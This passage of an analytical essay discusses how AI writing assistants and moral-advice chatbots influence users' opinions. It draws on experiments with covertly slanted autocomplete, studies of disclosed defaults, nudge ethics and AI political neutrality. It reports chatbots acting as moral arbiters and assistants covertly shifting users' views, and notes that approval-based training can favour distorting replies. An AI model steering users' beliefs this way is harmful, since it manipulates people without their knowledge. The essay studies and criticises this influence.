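Most people who bring moral questions to a chatbot are never offered a choice of ethical frameworks. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's analysis of 1.5 million conversations with its chatbot, which looked, among other things, for cases where users let the chatbot make value judgments for them. In some conversations, the chatbot acted as a moral arbiter. It called a partner or relative "toxic" or "narcissistic" and said what to do about the relationship, without asking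 what mattered to the user. Such labels describe a person and judge them at the same time.

Such problems were more common in conversations about relationships. Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, because a transcript seldom shows what a person valued beforehand or did afterwards. Among rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs, values or actions got more approval than average. A company that used such ratings to choose an adviser's default framework, or the wording of its verdicts, could end up favouring the version that leaves users the least to decide.

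## Biased writing assistants and whether disclosure protects users

A user who picks a utilitarian adviser at least knows which theory it is supposed to follow, but the writing assistants in email programs and word processors have no such label. An assistant that usually finishes sentences on one side of an issue can influence people without asking them anything or giving them advice. Telling people about the influence has mostly done little to reduce it, both in studies of writing assistants and in earlier studies of default settings.

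### Assistants with an opinion

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The rest had an assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-3, that suggested a continuation whenever they paused for three-quarters of a second. They could accept or ignore its suggestions. For half of these people, hidden instructions made the model argue that social media is good for society, and for the other half that it is bad.

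In a survey after the task, 45% of the people who had used the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone (Cohen's *d* = 0.22). The critical assistant shifted opinions about as far in the other direction (*d* = 0.19). The effects are small, but the task took only about six minutes.

Laziness doesn't explain the assistant's influence. People wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any of the assistant's words and accepted a full suggested sentence only 11.5% of the time. Those who spent four to six minutes on their posts still leaned towards the assistant's side in their writing, though less than those who finished in under 160 seconds.

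Jakesch and colleagues waited until the end to ask people what they had thought before writing, because people who have stated a view may feel bound to it. The groups' answers differed by 14% of a standard deviation. The groups may have differed by chance from the start, in which case part of the measured shift is also due to chance. But what people had just written may also have changed how they remembered their earlier views. If so, the daughter can't find out whether a chatbot changed her mind about Elm House by trying to recall what she thought before using it.

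### Opinions recorded weeks earlier

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,582 participants in total, the second of which addressed this problem. Dolan (2026) describes both in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardized testing in education. Some wrote alone, some received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which had been told to favour the tests, and others read a list of the model's arguments and then wrote without help. Everyone then gave opinions on several topics, most of them included to hide the study's purpose.

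People who used the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote alone. The list of arguments had a weaker effect. About 30% of the people with the assistant accepted none of its words, and their opinions shifted too. Because they chose to refuse the suggestions, they may differ from the rest in other ways. But in the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant refused its suggestions most often. If the same was true here, the refusers started further from its position, which makes their shift more striking.

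In the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before the writing task. Each person then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant, now running on GPT-4, leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes how, when a writer began with "In my view," the assistant proposed that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. The opinions of people who used the assistant moved towards its side, while the opinions of those who wrote alone did not change.

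About three-quarters of the people given the assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced, and most denied that it had influenced their thinking. In the 2023 experiment, only 10% of people noticed the slant when the suggestions matched their opinion, compared with 30% when the suggestions contradicted it. Users' ratings of balance are therefore as unreliable here as they are for patient decision aids, and least reliable among people whose opinions already match the tool's slant.

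Both experiments measured opinions soon after the writing, so it's unclear whether the shift lasts for weeks or grows with daily use. They also used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are long out of date, though newer models' suggestions are probably at least as convincing.

### Warnings before and after writing

Some participants in the second experiment read a warning before they wrote, and others learned of the bias right after writing. Their opinions shifted as much as everyone else's. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* quotes Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, as saying "nothing helped". Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the team had expected the warnings to work because similar ones help people resist misinformation.

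Reports of the warning differ. According to Dolan, it told people explicitly that the tool was biased. Scientific American describes it as a warning about misinformation, and Science News likens it to the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes. This matters because a general reminder to be careful doesn't tell people which way the suggestions lean or how far to correct for them. The researchers divided the 1,097 participants among four topics and several groups, so they could have missed a small benefit from the warning, though probably not a large one.

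Williams-Ceci now wonders whether a warning has to appear next to each suggestion as people write. They would at least see it while deciding what to say, but people tend to stop reading notices that appear every few seconds.

### Coming to believe what one has written

Williams-Ceci and Naaman's team suspects that the assistant changes opinions partly by changing what people write. Psychologists have several explanations for how writing could change opinions. According to cognitive dissonance theory, people who write something they don't quite believe feel uncomfortable and adjust their belief to match. According to self-perception theory, people who are unsure what they think infer it from what they have said and done, much as they would judge someone else. A third explanation is biased scanning, in which writing for one side keeps that side's reasons fresh, so they come to mind first when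 someone asks for an opinion. This explanation closely resembles query theory's account of framing.

The weaker effect of the list supports the idea that writing matters, since people who read it saw the arguments but got no help writing. But the timing also differed. People read the list once, before they began, whereas the assistant suggested arguments one at a time while people were working out what to say. If people who accept no suggestions also change their minds, copying isn't necessary for the effect. They may have put the assistant's points into their own words, or reading the points at that moment may have been enough. Williams-Ceci says the experiments were not designed to identify the mechanism, and *Reactive Writers* (2026) also treats how an assistant's ideas enter people's writing as poorly understood. An experimenter could isolate the role of writing by showing some people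 the same suggestions, at the same pace, while they read a stranger's essay.

### From suggested sentences to reflection questions

How far this applies to reflection aids depends on how writing assistants change people's views. If they do so mainly through the claims in the sentences they suggest, an aid that only asks questions is safer, because questions usually don't make claims. If people instead come to believe what they write, questions could be nearly as influential. For example, the daughter's second opening asks what her father wanted her to promise and what he was afraid of. She will answer in her own words about the promise, and may later take the length and warmth of her answer as evidence of how much the promise means to her.

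The effect of ordinary questions is probably smaller than half a point. The daughter can answer a question in ways its designer didn't expect, such as writing that her father was afraid of strangers but has grown fond of the nurse. The assistants in the experiments were also unusually persistent. Jakesch and colleagues found that their model started to agree with writers who argued strongly for the other side, so they inserted a second hidden instruction before each writer's latest sentence to keep the model on its assigned side. A chatbot without such an instruction is more likely to go along with the daughter than to keep pushing a different view. She also knows her father far better than most participants knew fracking, and self-perception theory applies mainly to people with weak opinions. Even so, the steering chatbot in the Hong Kong experiment ended every turn with a question and still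 changed people's moral ratings.

Some features of reflection aids work more like a writing assistant. After ten messages, a chatbot might tell the daughter, "It sounds as if your own health has to come first now," and she might reply "yes". She would then have accepted a sentence she didn't write, much as the essay writers did when they pressed the tab key. Journaling apps that expand users' entries similarly give them sentences they didn't write.

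A designer can lower this risk by asking users to write their own summary before the model offers one. Naaman told Science News that he turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts, so that he knows "the seed [of the idea] is mine". This habit is sensible, but the two experiments didn't test it.

### Showing users an assistant's values

Another kind of disclosure tells people what the assistant values instead of warning them that it is biased. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) had 149 people in India and the United States each write two short texts, such as a description of their favourite food or a request for two weeks' leave. GPT-4o suggested up to ten words at a time. Before writing, some people saw a bar chart of the AI's values, including how it ranked family, work and religion. The researchers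 made the chart by asking GPT-4o 15 questions from an international values survey, at least ten times each.

Among people who saw no chart, the AI wrote 36.4% of the characters in the finished texts. In one group that saw the chart, it wrote 23.8%, about a third less. Two other groups answered the survey themselves before writing, then saw either the same chart or one that compared their answers with the AI's. Their reliance on the AI fell by only about 13% on average, which could be due to chance. Gao and colleagues had expected the chart with people's own answers to work best.

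The large fall is hard to interpret because the group that showed it both saw a chart and skipped the survey before writing, while the group that saw no chart had answered the survey first. The fairest comparison is with the group that answered the survey and then saw the plain chart, and it showed no reliable effect on reliance. The test also treated each person's two texts as if different people had written them, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

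Gao and colleagues also measured how much of the AI's wording people kept but didn't measure their opinions. Williams-Ceci and colleagues' results suggest that an assistant can change the opinions of people who keep none of its words. People couldn't learn much about the suggestions from the chart either, since most suggestions were neutral on the values it displayed. If the chart worked at all, it was probably because it reminded people that the words came from somewhere else. Such a reminder may help the daughter keep a letter to her brother in her own voice, but there's little reason to think it would protect her opinions.

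### Defaults that people know about

Studies of disclosed defaults began earlier and are easier to interpret. Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015), in *Warning*, asked 758 people to complete an imaginary advance directive, a form that states which treatments a person would want if she became too ill to say. The researchers had already ticked an answer to each question, favouring prolonging life for some people and comfort for others. Half learned about this before filling in the form, and half afterwards. Everyone then completed a second form with nothing ticked. The explanation mentioned that other participants had received the opposite answers, so nobody had reason to take the ticks as medical advice.

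The table shows the average share of people who chose comfort over life-prolonging treatment, across five treatments such as feeding tubes and dialysis.

| When people chose | Comfort ticked | Prolonging life ticked | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning of the default | 46.9% | 30.2% | 17 points |
| After a warning about it | 50.7% | 41.2% | 10 points |
| On the blank form, after learning that they had had a default | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11 points |

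The gap was more than a third smaller after either kind of disclosure, and Loewenstein and colleagues conclude that a warning beforehand weakened the default's effect without removing it. The last row is the most worrying for reflection aids, because these people knew that someone had ticked their earlier answers at random, yet the ticks still influenced their answers on a fresh form. The default had no such effect on their general goal, with more than three-quarters choosing comfort over a longer life whichever answer the researchers had ticked. Defaults, like question wording, seem to matter most where people's preferences are not yet settled.

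In *Ethically Deployed Defaults* (2016), Steffel, Williams and Pogacar tested a more specific disclosure that explained what the default was meant to make people do. In one experiment, they offered free hot chocolate on a university campus. Some people saw a sign saying it came with whipped cream unless they asked otherwise, and others saw one saying it came without. Everyone took the cream when it was the default, and 6% did when it wasn't. When a second sign explained the default's purpose, the figures were 90% and 2%, so the gap narrowed only from 94 percentage points to 88.

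The results were similar for more serious choices. When 363 students imagined joining a social network, the default explained about 5% of the variation in how much personal information they shared, and the change disclosure made to the default's effect explained less than 0.1%. When 429 online workers chose how many paid surveys to complete, the figures were 15% and 0.2%.

*Transparency effects on policy compliance* describes the findings of these two studies and of a 2018 experiment by Bruns and colleagues as mainly null. The 2018 experiment set a default contribution towards cutting carbon emissions, and telling people about the default's likely influence, its purpose or both made no significant difference. *Fear of the Light*, by Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, later combined 19 studies of nudges, which steer people by changing how a choice is arranged without forbidding any option. It found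 that open nudges worked as well as hidden ones. A null result from one small study means little, but 19 studies together make a large effect of disclosure unlikely.

Steffel and colleagues think that people are willing to correct for a default but unable to. A default makes people think first of reasons to keep it, and knowing this doesn't bring the opposing reasons to mind. In their later experiments, asking people to say whether they preferred the default or its alternative reduced the effect, because it made them consider both. This suggests that a moral adviser with a default framework should instead ask users to choose between named frameworks, since disclosing the default will do little. The remedy is harder to apply to a slanted question, because a question has no single alternative. The designer of the daughter's first opening would have to write an alternative, offer both, and ask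 her which she wants to start with.

### What disclosure can do besides reducing influence

People expect disclosure to reduce a tool's influence on users, make that influence legitimate, and let outsiders check what the designer has done. Even if it doesn't reduce influence, disclosure can still be worth having for the other two purposes.

In 2011 a House of Lords report proposed judging nudges partly by how covert they are, but raised the concern that full openness would weaken them. The experiments suggest that this concern was mostly unfounded. If so, a health service could steer people openly without losing much influence, but disclosure would do little to help the daughter resist the steering.

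According to The Conversation's *Default choices have big impact*, participants in Steffel and colleagues' experiments judged a default fairer and more ethical when they knew its purpose in advance, and were more interested in dealing again with the person who had set it. *Options to design more ethical and still successful default nudges* also lists disclosure of intent among the features that affect whether a default is legitimate.

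Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and Kantorowicz (2021) go further in *To follow or not to follow the herd*, concluding that if people keep following a nudge when they know about it and how it works, this signals that they don't object to the choice it favours. But this is weak evidence of consent. The warned essay writers changed their opinions anyway, and if Steffel and colleagues are right, some people follow a disclosed default because they don't know how to counter it. Disclosure contributes to legitimacy by giving people something to act on. If the first opening includes a note that a nurse wrote it because she had watched carers collapse, the daughter can ask the nurse about it, complain to the hospital or use another aid, even if her answers come out the same.

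A designer could also abuse the trust that disclosure creates. *Transparency effects on policy compliance* argues that disclosure can make a default more effective, partly because an adviser who volunteers her aims seems more credible. A company could therefore persuade more people by announcing its writing assistant's slant in a friendly sentence. Users' feeling that they have been treated fairly doesn't show that the assistant is fair, so someone else has to examine it.

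Outsiders are better placed than users to check an assistant for slant. Jakesch and colleagues call the influence they found "latent persuasion", because the opinions built into a model may be invisible to users, policymakers and even its developers, and they want people to monitor those opinions. A researcher or a carers' group can read an assistant's instructions and test its replies without having to resist its influence while thinking about their own father. Most participants in the 2023 experiment missed a slant that was obvious in the hidden instructions, which told the model to explain why social media was good or bad for society. The slant was also obvious in the instructions for the steering chatbot in Hong Kong.

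OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents that describe how they want their models to behave, and these are most useful to outside testers and critics. Few users will read them before asking about a parent's care, and the experiments above give little reason to think that reading them would protect anyone. But if a company writes that its model should present several views on contested questions, testers can count how often it does, and critics can object to the rule. The documents state what developers intend, which training may not achieve, and they leave out the instructions that other companies add when they build products on a model. A hospital's chatbot could run on a thoroughly documented model and still begin with the daughter's sleep because of one line the hospital wrote, so the hospital should publish that line too.

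## The cafeteria argument and what unavoidable framing permits

If a hospital publishes the line that makes its chatbot begin with the daughter's sleep, a carers' group may ask why it chose that line. The hospital could answer that the chatbot had to begin with something. The economist Richard Thaler and the law professor Cass Sunstein used a similar answer as the basis for their well-known defence of steering people. In *Libertarian Paternalism* (2003), they imagine the director of a company cafeteria who discovers that the order of the food affects what people choose. She could arrange it in the way she thinks would leave customers best off, at random, or maliciously, to make them as obese as possible. Thaler and Sunstein ask whether anyone would recommend the last two.

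Sunstein and Thaler (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, consider a fourth strategy for the cafeteria director, which is to give customers what they would choose on their own. They reply that if the order of the food sways customers, those customers may have had no firm preference before she arranged it. Their position is paternalistic because it aims to make customers better off, and libertarian because customers can still take the dessert. Thaler (2008), in *Master Class 2008*, put it this way: "Given that we can't avoid meddling, let's meddle in a good way."

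The table sets out the argument step by step, with a version for reflection aids.

| Step | Cafeteria | Reflection aid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The food must stand in some order. | The aid must open with some question and describe the options in some words. |
| 2 | The order affects what people choose. | The questions and words affect what users conclude. |
| 3 | So the director can't avoid influencing her customers. | So the designer can't avoid influencing her users. |
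| 4 | She can arrange the food for their good, at random, to harm them, or to match what they would choose anyway. | She can pick questions for users' good, at random, to harm them, or to match what they would have asked themselves. |
| 5 | Random and harmful orders are worse, and people without settled preferences give her nothing to match. | Random and harmful questions are worse, and people who are still undecided give her little to match. |
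| 6 | So she should choose the order that is best for them and leave every dish available. | So she should ask whatever leads users to the decision that is best for them and leave every conclusion open. |

### How much influence is unavoidable

The first step is plainly true, and there is good evidence for the second. At one American company, 49% of new employees initially joined the retirement savings plan when they had to sign up to be included. When the company enrolled them automatically and let them leave, 86% were in the plan. Car insurance provided a natural experiment. The default policy in New Jersey was cheaper but didn't include the full right to sue, which drivers could pay to add. The default in Pennsylvania was more expensive and included the full right, which drivers could give up for a lower price. About 20% of New Jersey drivers had the full right to sue, compared with 75%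 in Pennsylvania. Sunstein and Thaler see no reason to think that people in the two states wanted different things.

People can also influence others while trying not to. Sunstein and Thaler describe researchers who wanted to learn how much people would pay for safer roads. The researchers worried that the first sum they showed might sway the answers, so they started a random half of the participants at £25 and the other half at £75. For one reduction in risk, people who started at £25 would pay at most £149, while people who started at £75 would pay at least £232. Like the designer of a reflection aid, these researchers hoped to discover people's values without changing them.

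The third step is therefore correct if it means that a designer will have some influence, but she partly controls how much. Sunstein and Thaler accept that no framing would persuade most employees to save 99% of their income. Putting both figures in the Elm House sentence reduces the influence of its wording, and drawing odds on a wheel removed the decoy effect. The law professor Gregory Mitchell similarly objected that a planner who values liberty should try to weaken such influences before using them. For example, the director could replace the line of food with an open room where customers see every counter from the door. The designer could show the daughter a list of topics and let her start anywhere.

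Thaler and Sunstein could reply that the open room is an arrangement too. They observe that when paternalism seems absent, it is usually because the starting point looks so natural that nobody notices its effects. That is a good reason not to trust appearances, but one arrangement can have a smaller effect than another, and a split ballot can distinguish a small effect from a hidden one.

### From some influence to good influence

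The philosopher Jamie Kelly accepts that influence is unavoidable but denies that paternalism is. *Libertarian paternalism, utilitarianism, and justice* points out that a cafeteria director who gives the best places to whichever supplier pays the largest bribe also influences her customers, though she isn't trying to make them better off. Thaler and Sunstein define a paternalistic policy by its aim of making people better off, but they also write of "paternalism, in the form of effects on individual choices". Paternalism in the second sense is unavoidable, but even the bribed director practises it. They recommend paternalism in the first sense, which she avoids.

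The reasoning has a more general gap. A newspaper must lead with some story, but that doesn't justify leading with a false rumour. If nobody has a duty to do the impossible, designers do nothing wrong merely by framing, since every aid needs a frame. But this doesn't show which frames are acceptable, or that a designer who has only bad ones should publish an aid at all.

Kelly argues that a decent planner who has ruled out bribery, malice and chance can still be guided by something other than her customers' good, contrary to what a defender might say. His example is a cafeteria in Ohio that can put one dish at the front of the line. Sea bass from Chile would be healthier for the customers, but egg salad from a local farm would be better for the environment. A director who chooses the egg salad means well, but she is serving everyone's interests, not only her customers'. Similarly, a legislator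 who wants to help the poorest citizens could describe a tax rise as continuing last year's rate of increase, because voters dislike departures from the status quo. Planners can use research on framing to predict the effects of these choices, but not to decide whose good to pursue.

This matters more for the daughter than for someone choosing lunch, because her father will live with the result, and a question that is good for her may be bad for him. Kelly considers the argument that people with power over others' choices have a duty to benefit those others, and replies that a utilitarian would still use the power for everyone's good. The argument is stronger for reflection aids than for public policy, because the designer has offered to help a particular person, as a counsellor does. But the designer has offered to help the daughter think, and a duty to do that well doesn't permit the designer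 to decide what she should conclude.

### Influence that someone intends

Thaler and Sunstein hold that an employer who enrols staff automatically meddles no more than one who doesn't, because both arrangements affect what employees do. This treats intended and unintended influence as morally alike. The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch disagree, arguing, according to Gingerich (2015), that attempts to undermine a person's control over her own deliberation are, on the face of it, as threatening to liberty as open coercion. Collins's *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* quotes them comparing a driver who wears a seat belt only because she has to with a man who brushes his teeth under the influence of a subliminal message. The driver, unlike the man, has at least chosen to obey, from limited options. Their objection applies directly to reflection aids, whose purpose is to affect deliberation.

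Suppose one nurse writes the first opening because she thinks of sleep first. Another nurse tests ten openings and keeps the one after which the most carers choose Elm House. If both end up with the same words, the daughter probably responds in the same way. But the second nurse would replace the opening if carers began to resist it, so her influence is likely to last. She is also trying to determine the daughter's conclusion, which the designer of a reflection aid is not supposed to do. *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence* (Parmer, 2023) describes this kind of manipulation, in which designers rely on people to guide themselves towards the designers' ends. The daughter might reason well at every step and still reach the conclusion the nurse wanted.

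Once the first nurse learns from a split ballot that her opening moves carers towards Elm House, keeping it is a decision, and she is no longer blameless. A company that trains a chatbot on users' approval has a degree of responsibility between those of the two nurses, because the training can favour questions that push people in some direction without anyone intending it. The company's lack of intention is a weak excuse if it could easily have measured the effect.

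In *The Ethics of Nudge*, Bovens (2008) asks how open this kind of steering has to be. He thinks that many nudges "work best in the dark", although the experiments on disclosed defaults suggest that openness weakens them only slightly. He requires only that a watchful person could notice the arrangement and work out its purpose, so the cafeteria doesn't need a sign beside the fruit. Subliminal images fail this test because nobody can notice a particular one without special equipment.

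Bovens wants everyone to be able to unmask the manipulation for themselves. A printed worksheet meets this standard because the daughter can reread it and show it to a friend. A chatbot meets it only in part. She can see that it asked about her sleep, but however watchful she is, she can't see what it would have asked if she had mentioned the promise first. Having outside testers compare many conversations would meet the standard only if they published what they found.

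### What is best for someone who is still deciding

The last step of the argument requires the designer to know what is best for the user. Thaler and Sunstein treat a choice as inferior if the person would change it given complete information, unlimited mental ability and no lack of willpower. When a planner can't measure welfare directly, they suggest that she copy what most people would choose if they had to choose explicitly, require everyone to choose, or use the arrangement that the fewest people opt out of.

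They admit that the first may be circular, because the majority's choice may itself depend on the starting point. The third can fail for the same reason. It works for retirement savings, since few people leave the plan after automatic enrolment while many join it when they have to sign up. But about 20% of drivers in New Jersey and 25% in Pennsylvania moved away from their state's default, so counting those who opt out barely distinguishes between two opposite defaults. Counting how many carers later regret their decision could fail in the same way, because if each opening helps to form the preference that users end up with, most users of both may be content.

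In *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, Hausman (2022) raises the underlying objection that correcting a choice requires a standard of correctness. Thaler and Sunstein's standard is the person's own "purified" preferences, those she would have without her errors. That standard conflicts with the finding that people have no stable ranking of their options. If Hausman is right, the daughter might have no answer even without her tiredness and her mistakes about Elm House, because she hasn't decided how much the promise counts.

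Sunstein's main reply is that the critics have no better alternative. In a blog post defending libertarian paternalism, he argues that it is unhelpful to contrast individual choice with government, since governments inevitably set default rules. For him, the question is how to make those rules as good as possible while preserving free choice. He and Thaler add that the freedom to refuse reduces the danger from confused or ill-motivated planners. In *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, Sunstein compares good nudges to GPS devices, which help people get where they want to go, and notes that an opponent of paternalism could still welcome some nudges, such as allergy warnings.

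The comparison with GPS works well for someone who wants a comfortable retirement but keeps forgetting to fill in the form, and for the parts of the daughter's decision that concern fees or the risk of falls. But she is using the aid partly because she hasn't settled on a goal. Sunstein and Thaler recognize this limit in a footnote, where they decline to say whether people choose well when they marry young or have an abortion, because such questions involve contested value judgments. The daughter's promise raises the same kind of question.

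The freedom to refuse also protects the daughter less than it protects a diner. A diner can see the fruit and walk past it, but the daughter has to read a question before she can skip it, and by then it may have changed what she thinks of next. She can reject the conclusion a designer intended more easily than she can reject the designer's choice of subject.

Bovens gives a better account of when steering is acceptable. He worries less about nudges that help people act on preferences they already have, despite forgetfulness, weakness of will or queasiness, than about nudges that push them towards things they don't want. If the daughter wants to ask her father about his wishes but keeps putting it off because the subject upsets her, a prompt to do it this week would serve her aim, but one that makes the promise look childish would not.

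### Four conclusions from one premise

Some critics regard the claim that paternalism is inevitable as a trick. Econlib's *Escaping Paternalism Book Club Part 5* reports that Rizzo and Whitman include it in a list of paternalists' "escape routes". Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* suggests that the claim is itself a frame, which works because people tend to accept descriptions as given. The complaint is fair when someone switches between the four conclusions below without saying so.

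| Conclusion | What it needs besides the fact that some frame is unavoidable |
|---|---|
| Framing as such is no wrong | Nobody has a duty to do the impossible |
| The designer owes a justification for her frame | She could have used a different frame with different effects, and people who influence others' important decisions should be able to defend how they do it |
| The designer may steer users towards their own good | She knows what is good for them apart from what the aid leads them to want, nobody else's claim outweighs it, and the steering leaves them in control of their own thinking |
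| Anything goes | No frame is better than any other |

The first conclusion follows almost immediately, but it permits very little. It answers the objection that the first opening has any slant at all, but not an objection to its particular slant.

The second needs only modest premises. Even the cafeteria argument supports it, since Thaler and Sunstein want planners to avoid random, arbitrary or harmful effects. The nurse can justify bringing up sleep by saying that exhausted carers often overlook their own health. She would struggle to justify printing only "seven in ten have settled", because adding the other figure would take only a few words. Having to choose something is also a weaker excuse when she has more alternatives. The writer of a printed booklet may have thought of only two openings, while an AI developer can compare hundreds before releasing a model.

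The third conclusion holds in some cases, such as correcting a patient's mistaken belief about a risk. It needs far more support when the user is deciding what to value. Designers who rely on it often have evidence only that they can predict which way a question will move people.

A designer who says that every question is slanted, and that hers is therefore as good as any other, contradicts the cafeteria argument, even if she quotes it. Thaler and Sunstein reject the director who tries to make her customers obese, so they must think that some arrangements are better than others.

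### Neutrality as a matter of degree

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) draw a different lesson from a similar premise about AI. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, they argue that a language model can't be politically neutral, because moderate views are political too and declining to take a side tends to help whichever side is stronger. They add that models learn from biased human writing and ratings, and that even a model that was neutral on average could give slanted individual answers. But they also cite the philosopher Raz for the view that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and conclude that developers should try to get closer to it.

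Fisher and colleagues describe eight ways to approximate political neutrality. For a single answer, a model can refuse, respond without answering directly, present all the reasonable views, or label its own slant. A whole system can treat all users alike, mirror each user's views, or come with a published account of its leanings. People can also have access to many systems with different leanings. None of these methods satisfies all five of the paper's criteria, which are usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and users' control. Treating all users alike comes closest, failing only on users' control.

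A chatbot that refused to discuss the father's care would not help the daughter. Presenting all the reasonable views suits a reflection aid better, but somebody must decide which views are reasonable, and Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that this is contentious. They took the idea of mirroring from therapists who repeat a patient's thought to stay neutral. A chatbot that repeated the daughter's worry about sleep would add little of its own but could strengthen whichever concern she happened to mention first.

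Fisher and colleagues also tested how models answer political questions, after deciding which method suited each kind of question. GPT-4o gave several views on 99.3% of the questions about political opinions, as they wanted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave several views on 68.8% of the questions about universal human rights, where they wanted a direct answer. These models are now old, and GPT-4o classified all the answers, including its own, with 75% agreement in a human check. The test is therefore more useful as an example of the method's limits than as a comparison of models. Fisher and colleagues call the desired responses subjective, so even a measure of approximate neutrality depends on someone's judgment about which questions are open.

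Still, the idea that slant is a matter of degree is more useful to designers than the cafeteria argument, because it gives them a reason to reduce their slant before they look for a good one. People who disagree about where the neutral point lies can often agree about which of two aids is further from it. The nurse and the chaplain might both accept that an opening that mentions both sleep and the promise is fairer than their own. Their agreement would be some evidence of improvement, but it wouldn't prove the new opening neutral, since both of them had left out money.

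### Ways to lessen the designer's influence

An employer can avoid setting a default by requiring employees to say whether they want to join the savings plan. Thaler and Sunstein report that this produces more enrolment than waiting for people to sign up but less than enrolling them automatically, so requiring a choice also affects the outcome. They add that it is partly paternalistic, because some people would rather not choose. A reflection aid could ask the daughter whether to begin with her health, her father's safety or her promise. She would control the order, but the designer would still write the list and need a default for tired carers who pick "you decide".

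Thaler and Sunstein reject random order in the cafeteria, where the director knows that fruit is healthier than dessert. A designer who doesn't know whether sleep or the promise should come first has more reason to choose at random, because then nobody is aiming at a result and carers don't all get the same push. The order still influences each user, and the designer still chooses which questions go into the draw.

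One option is to let several aids compete, which Fisher and colleagues call neutrality through diversity. They trace it to the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes's idea that the best ideas win in open competition. They think it doesn't exist yet for AI, because most models lean the same way politically and companies rarely publish their models' leanings. People also tend to prefer models that reinforce their own views. Sunstein and Thaler note that a cafeteria with terrible food will lose customers, but competition still leaves the director a lot of freedom where people's preferences are unsettled. Companies that sell reflection aids would therefore compete mainly on how users feel about them.

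Even if a daughter used both openings, neither would prompt her to find out what her father wants now. Competition would help her more if a carers' group compared the aids and published what each leaves out.

The aid can have the daughter write down her questions before it shows her any. Of the four methods, this one leaves the designer the least control, but the wording of the invitation still frames her questions. "What are you trying to decide?" leaves her more room than "What is worrying you?", which invites worries. Her questions will also reflect whatever she has heard from her brother or read in a leaflet, so the aid should openly add to them afterwards, as with her list of options.

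### Building skill instead of steering

The psychologist Ralph Hertwig and the philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff offer "boosts" as an alternative to nudges. Boosts build people's competence to make their own choices. A standard example is teaching people to turn percentages into counts, so that a patient can work out for herself what a positive screening result means. A boost needs the person's cooperation, and she keeps the skill after she stops using the aid. Boosts also respond to Bovens's worry that constant nudging could leave people less able to take responsibility for their own lives, though he regards this as an open question that would be hard to test.

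A reflection aid could teach the daughter to restate "seven in ten have settled" as "three in ten have not", and to ask what is missing from any list of options. This takes time, and she has little of it. In the framing experiments, most people didn't reframe a problem unprompted, even if they enjoyed thinking. But those experiments didn't teach people to reframe, so they provide little evidence about whether teaching works.

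The designer still chooses which skills to teach. Lessons about probabilities would help the daughter judge the risk of a fall more than they would help her judge what she owes her father. For that question, it might be better to teach her to work out who else has a claim on the decision and what each of them would say. She could then use the same skill on the aid itself by asking whether its designer had spoken to anyone like her father.
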